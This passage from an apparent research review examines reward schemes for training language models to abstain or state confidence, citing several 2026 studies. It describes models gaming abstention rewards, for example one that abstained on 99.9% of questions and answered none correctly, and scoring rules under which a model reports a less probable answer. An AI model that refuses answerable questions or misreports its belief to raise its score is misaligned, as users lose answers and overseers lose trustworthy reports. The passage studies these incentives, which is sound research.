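Exact-match reward gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know, but a small change does. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −k and "I don't know" 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > k/(1 + k).

The threshold is 50% if k is 1, 75% if k is 3 and 90% if k is 9. Whenever answering is worthwhile, the most probable answer is still the best one.

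Rewarding abstention can also stall training, because saying "I don't know" is an easy way to get a mediocre score. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. A model trained from scratch reached 49.3% accuracy with no abstention reward. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, although in theory it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. A model that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches avoided this problem. With an abstention reward of 0.2, it declined 23.9% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 64.9%.

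Zhang and colleagues then made the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If an earlier version of the model answered a question correctly with frequency p, abstaining earns 1 − p^γ, where a smaller γ encourages answering. They also lowered this reward when the model abstained more often than expected and raised it when the model abstained less often. With γ at 0.2, the model trained from scratch abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% of all questions correctly. Without the adjustment for overall abstention, this setting makes answering worthwhile when the chance of success is above roughly 25%. Because the adjustment moves this threshold during training, a reader can't translate the model's "not enough information" into a specific confidence level.

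In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach one model to follow any threshold. They drew a threshold t at random for each mathematics question, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model hardly responded to the threshold. It abstained too often even at t = 0, when wrong answers carried no penalty, and its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

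Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. At t = 0.99, for instance, the model loses 99 points for one mistake. Wu and colleagues used GRPO for this run, so the scaling problem that He and colleagues identified may also have contributed.

In their second method, the model stated a confidence q with every answer, and comparing q with t determined whether it abstained. They rewarded the answer and its confidence with 2qc − q², the version of the repaired confidence reward for answers graded right or wrong. On the 2024 AIME problems, this model got 75.5% right, compared with 70.5% after ordinary training, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.22.

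Some of this carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, although Wu and colleagues had trained the model only on mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 for the original model. Since it got only about 6% of these questions right, any general drop in confidence would have reduced the error. But the model also got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%.

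A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to show or withhold each answer. The selector can't push the model towards a near miss, because it doesn't change the model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared such a selector with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it scored worse than abstaining on every question. Training the answering model itself brought no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions.

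### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the scoring rule applies mainly to tests, but it also bears on what counts as a misreport. In one version, they tell the model that abstaining earns 75% of full credit and that it should abstain when its chance of being right is below 75%. This creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error.

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but slightly more accurate when the instructions were to guess. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without this instruction therefore came more from abstaining than from a lack of knowledge.

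Kalai and colleagues also gave four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, thresholds from 0 to 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained, because they gave too many wrong answers.

Smaller models may respond to the wording instead of the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which no fixed belief can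 justify. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, they barely took the threshold into account.

Stating the scoring rule in a question can make an answer honest that would otherwise be a misreport, because the rule changes what the model is being asked. If the bridge question includes a rule that deducts 0.05 points for each year of error, the model is being asked for the year with the best expected score, and 1900 is an honest reply. *Honesty over Accuracy (2025)* tested 11 leading models with such rules, one of which deducted 100 points for a wrong answer and gave none for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that is 95% sure should say "I don't know", and a reader who knows the rule will understand that the model may still have a strong opinion. The same reply would mislead someone who had only asked what the model thinks.

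Stating the rule protects readers who see it, but not someone who later hears "1900" without it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and that grading responses only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves no place for phrases such as "I would guess". It is also unclear what a model trained with stated rules will do when a question has none.

### Abstention does not remove the incentive for near misses

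Letting the model abstain doesn't make its most likely answer the best one if wrong answers still earn partial credit. Suppose the bridge grader gives 0 for "I don't know" and 1 for the right year, with the score falling in a straight line to −1.5 for a year that is 20 or more years off, so an error of ten years earns −0.25. The model still gives 1890 a 40% chance and the other two years 30% each.

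| Report | Average with partial credit | Average with no credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | −0.125 | −0.50 |
| 1900 | +0.125 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Without partial credit, the model should abstain, because no year reaches the 60% threshold. With it, the best report is 1900, which has only a 30% chance of being right. A larger penalty would eventually make abstaining best, but the penalty would never put 1890 ahead of 1900, whatever its size. The threshold now applies to expected credit, so a reader can't infer that an answer has at least a 60% chance of being right.

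### Comparing the options

The next table compares the rewards for questions that ask for the most likely answer. All of them need training questions whose answers can be checked, and some need more than a reference answer.

| Reward | Learning signal | Best final answer | Uncertainty reported | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Weak when right answers are rare | Most probable | None | Reference answer |
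| Credit for near misses | Stronger early on, but can stall | May be less probable | None | Reference answer and measure of closeness |
| Credit for steps | Strong even when no attempt succeeds | Most probable, given the steps | None | Worked solution and a judge of steps |
| Exact match with credit for abstaining | Weak, and can collapse into refusal | Most probable, or "I don't know" | Whether confidence exceeds a threshold | Reference answer |
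| Exact match with a rewarded confidence | Weaker than exact match on hard questions | Most probable | Probability of being right | Reference answer |

In problems with a worked solution, a developer could combine two of these by giving credit for steps and adding 2qc − q² for the final answer and its confidence. Suppose the model has earned a share f of the available points from the steps, and its final answer has probability p. Its best choice is to state p as its confidence, which brings its total to f + (1 − f)p + p² on average. This total rises with p, so the most probable answer is still best. As with step credit alone, a model could still gain by stating intermediate results it doubts. None of these studies tested this combination.
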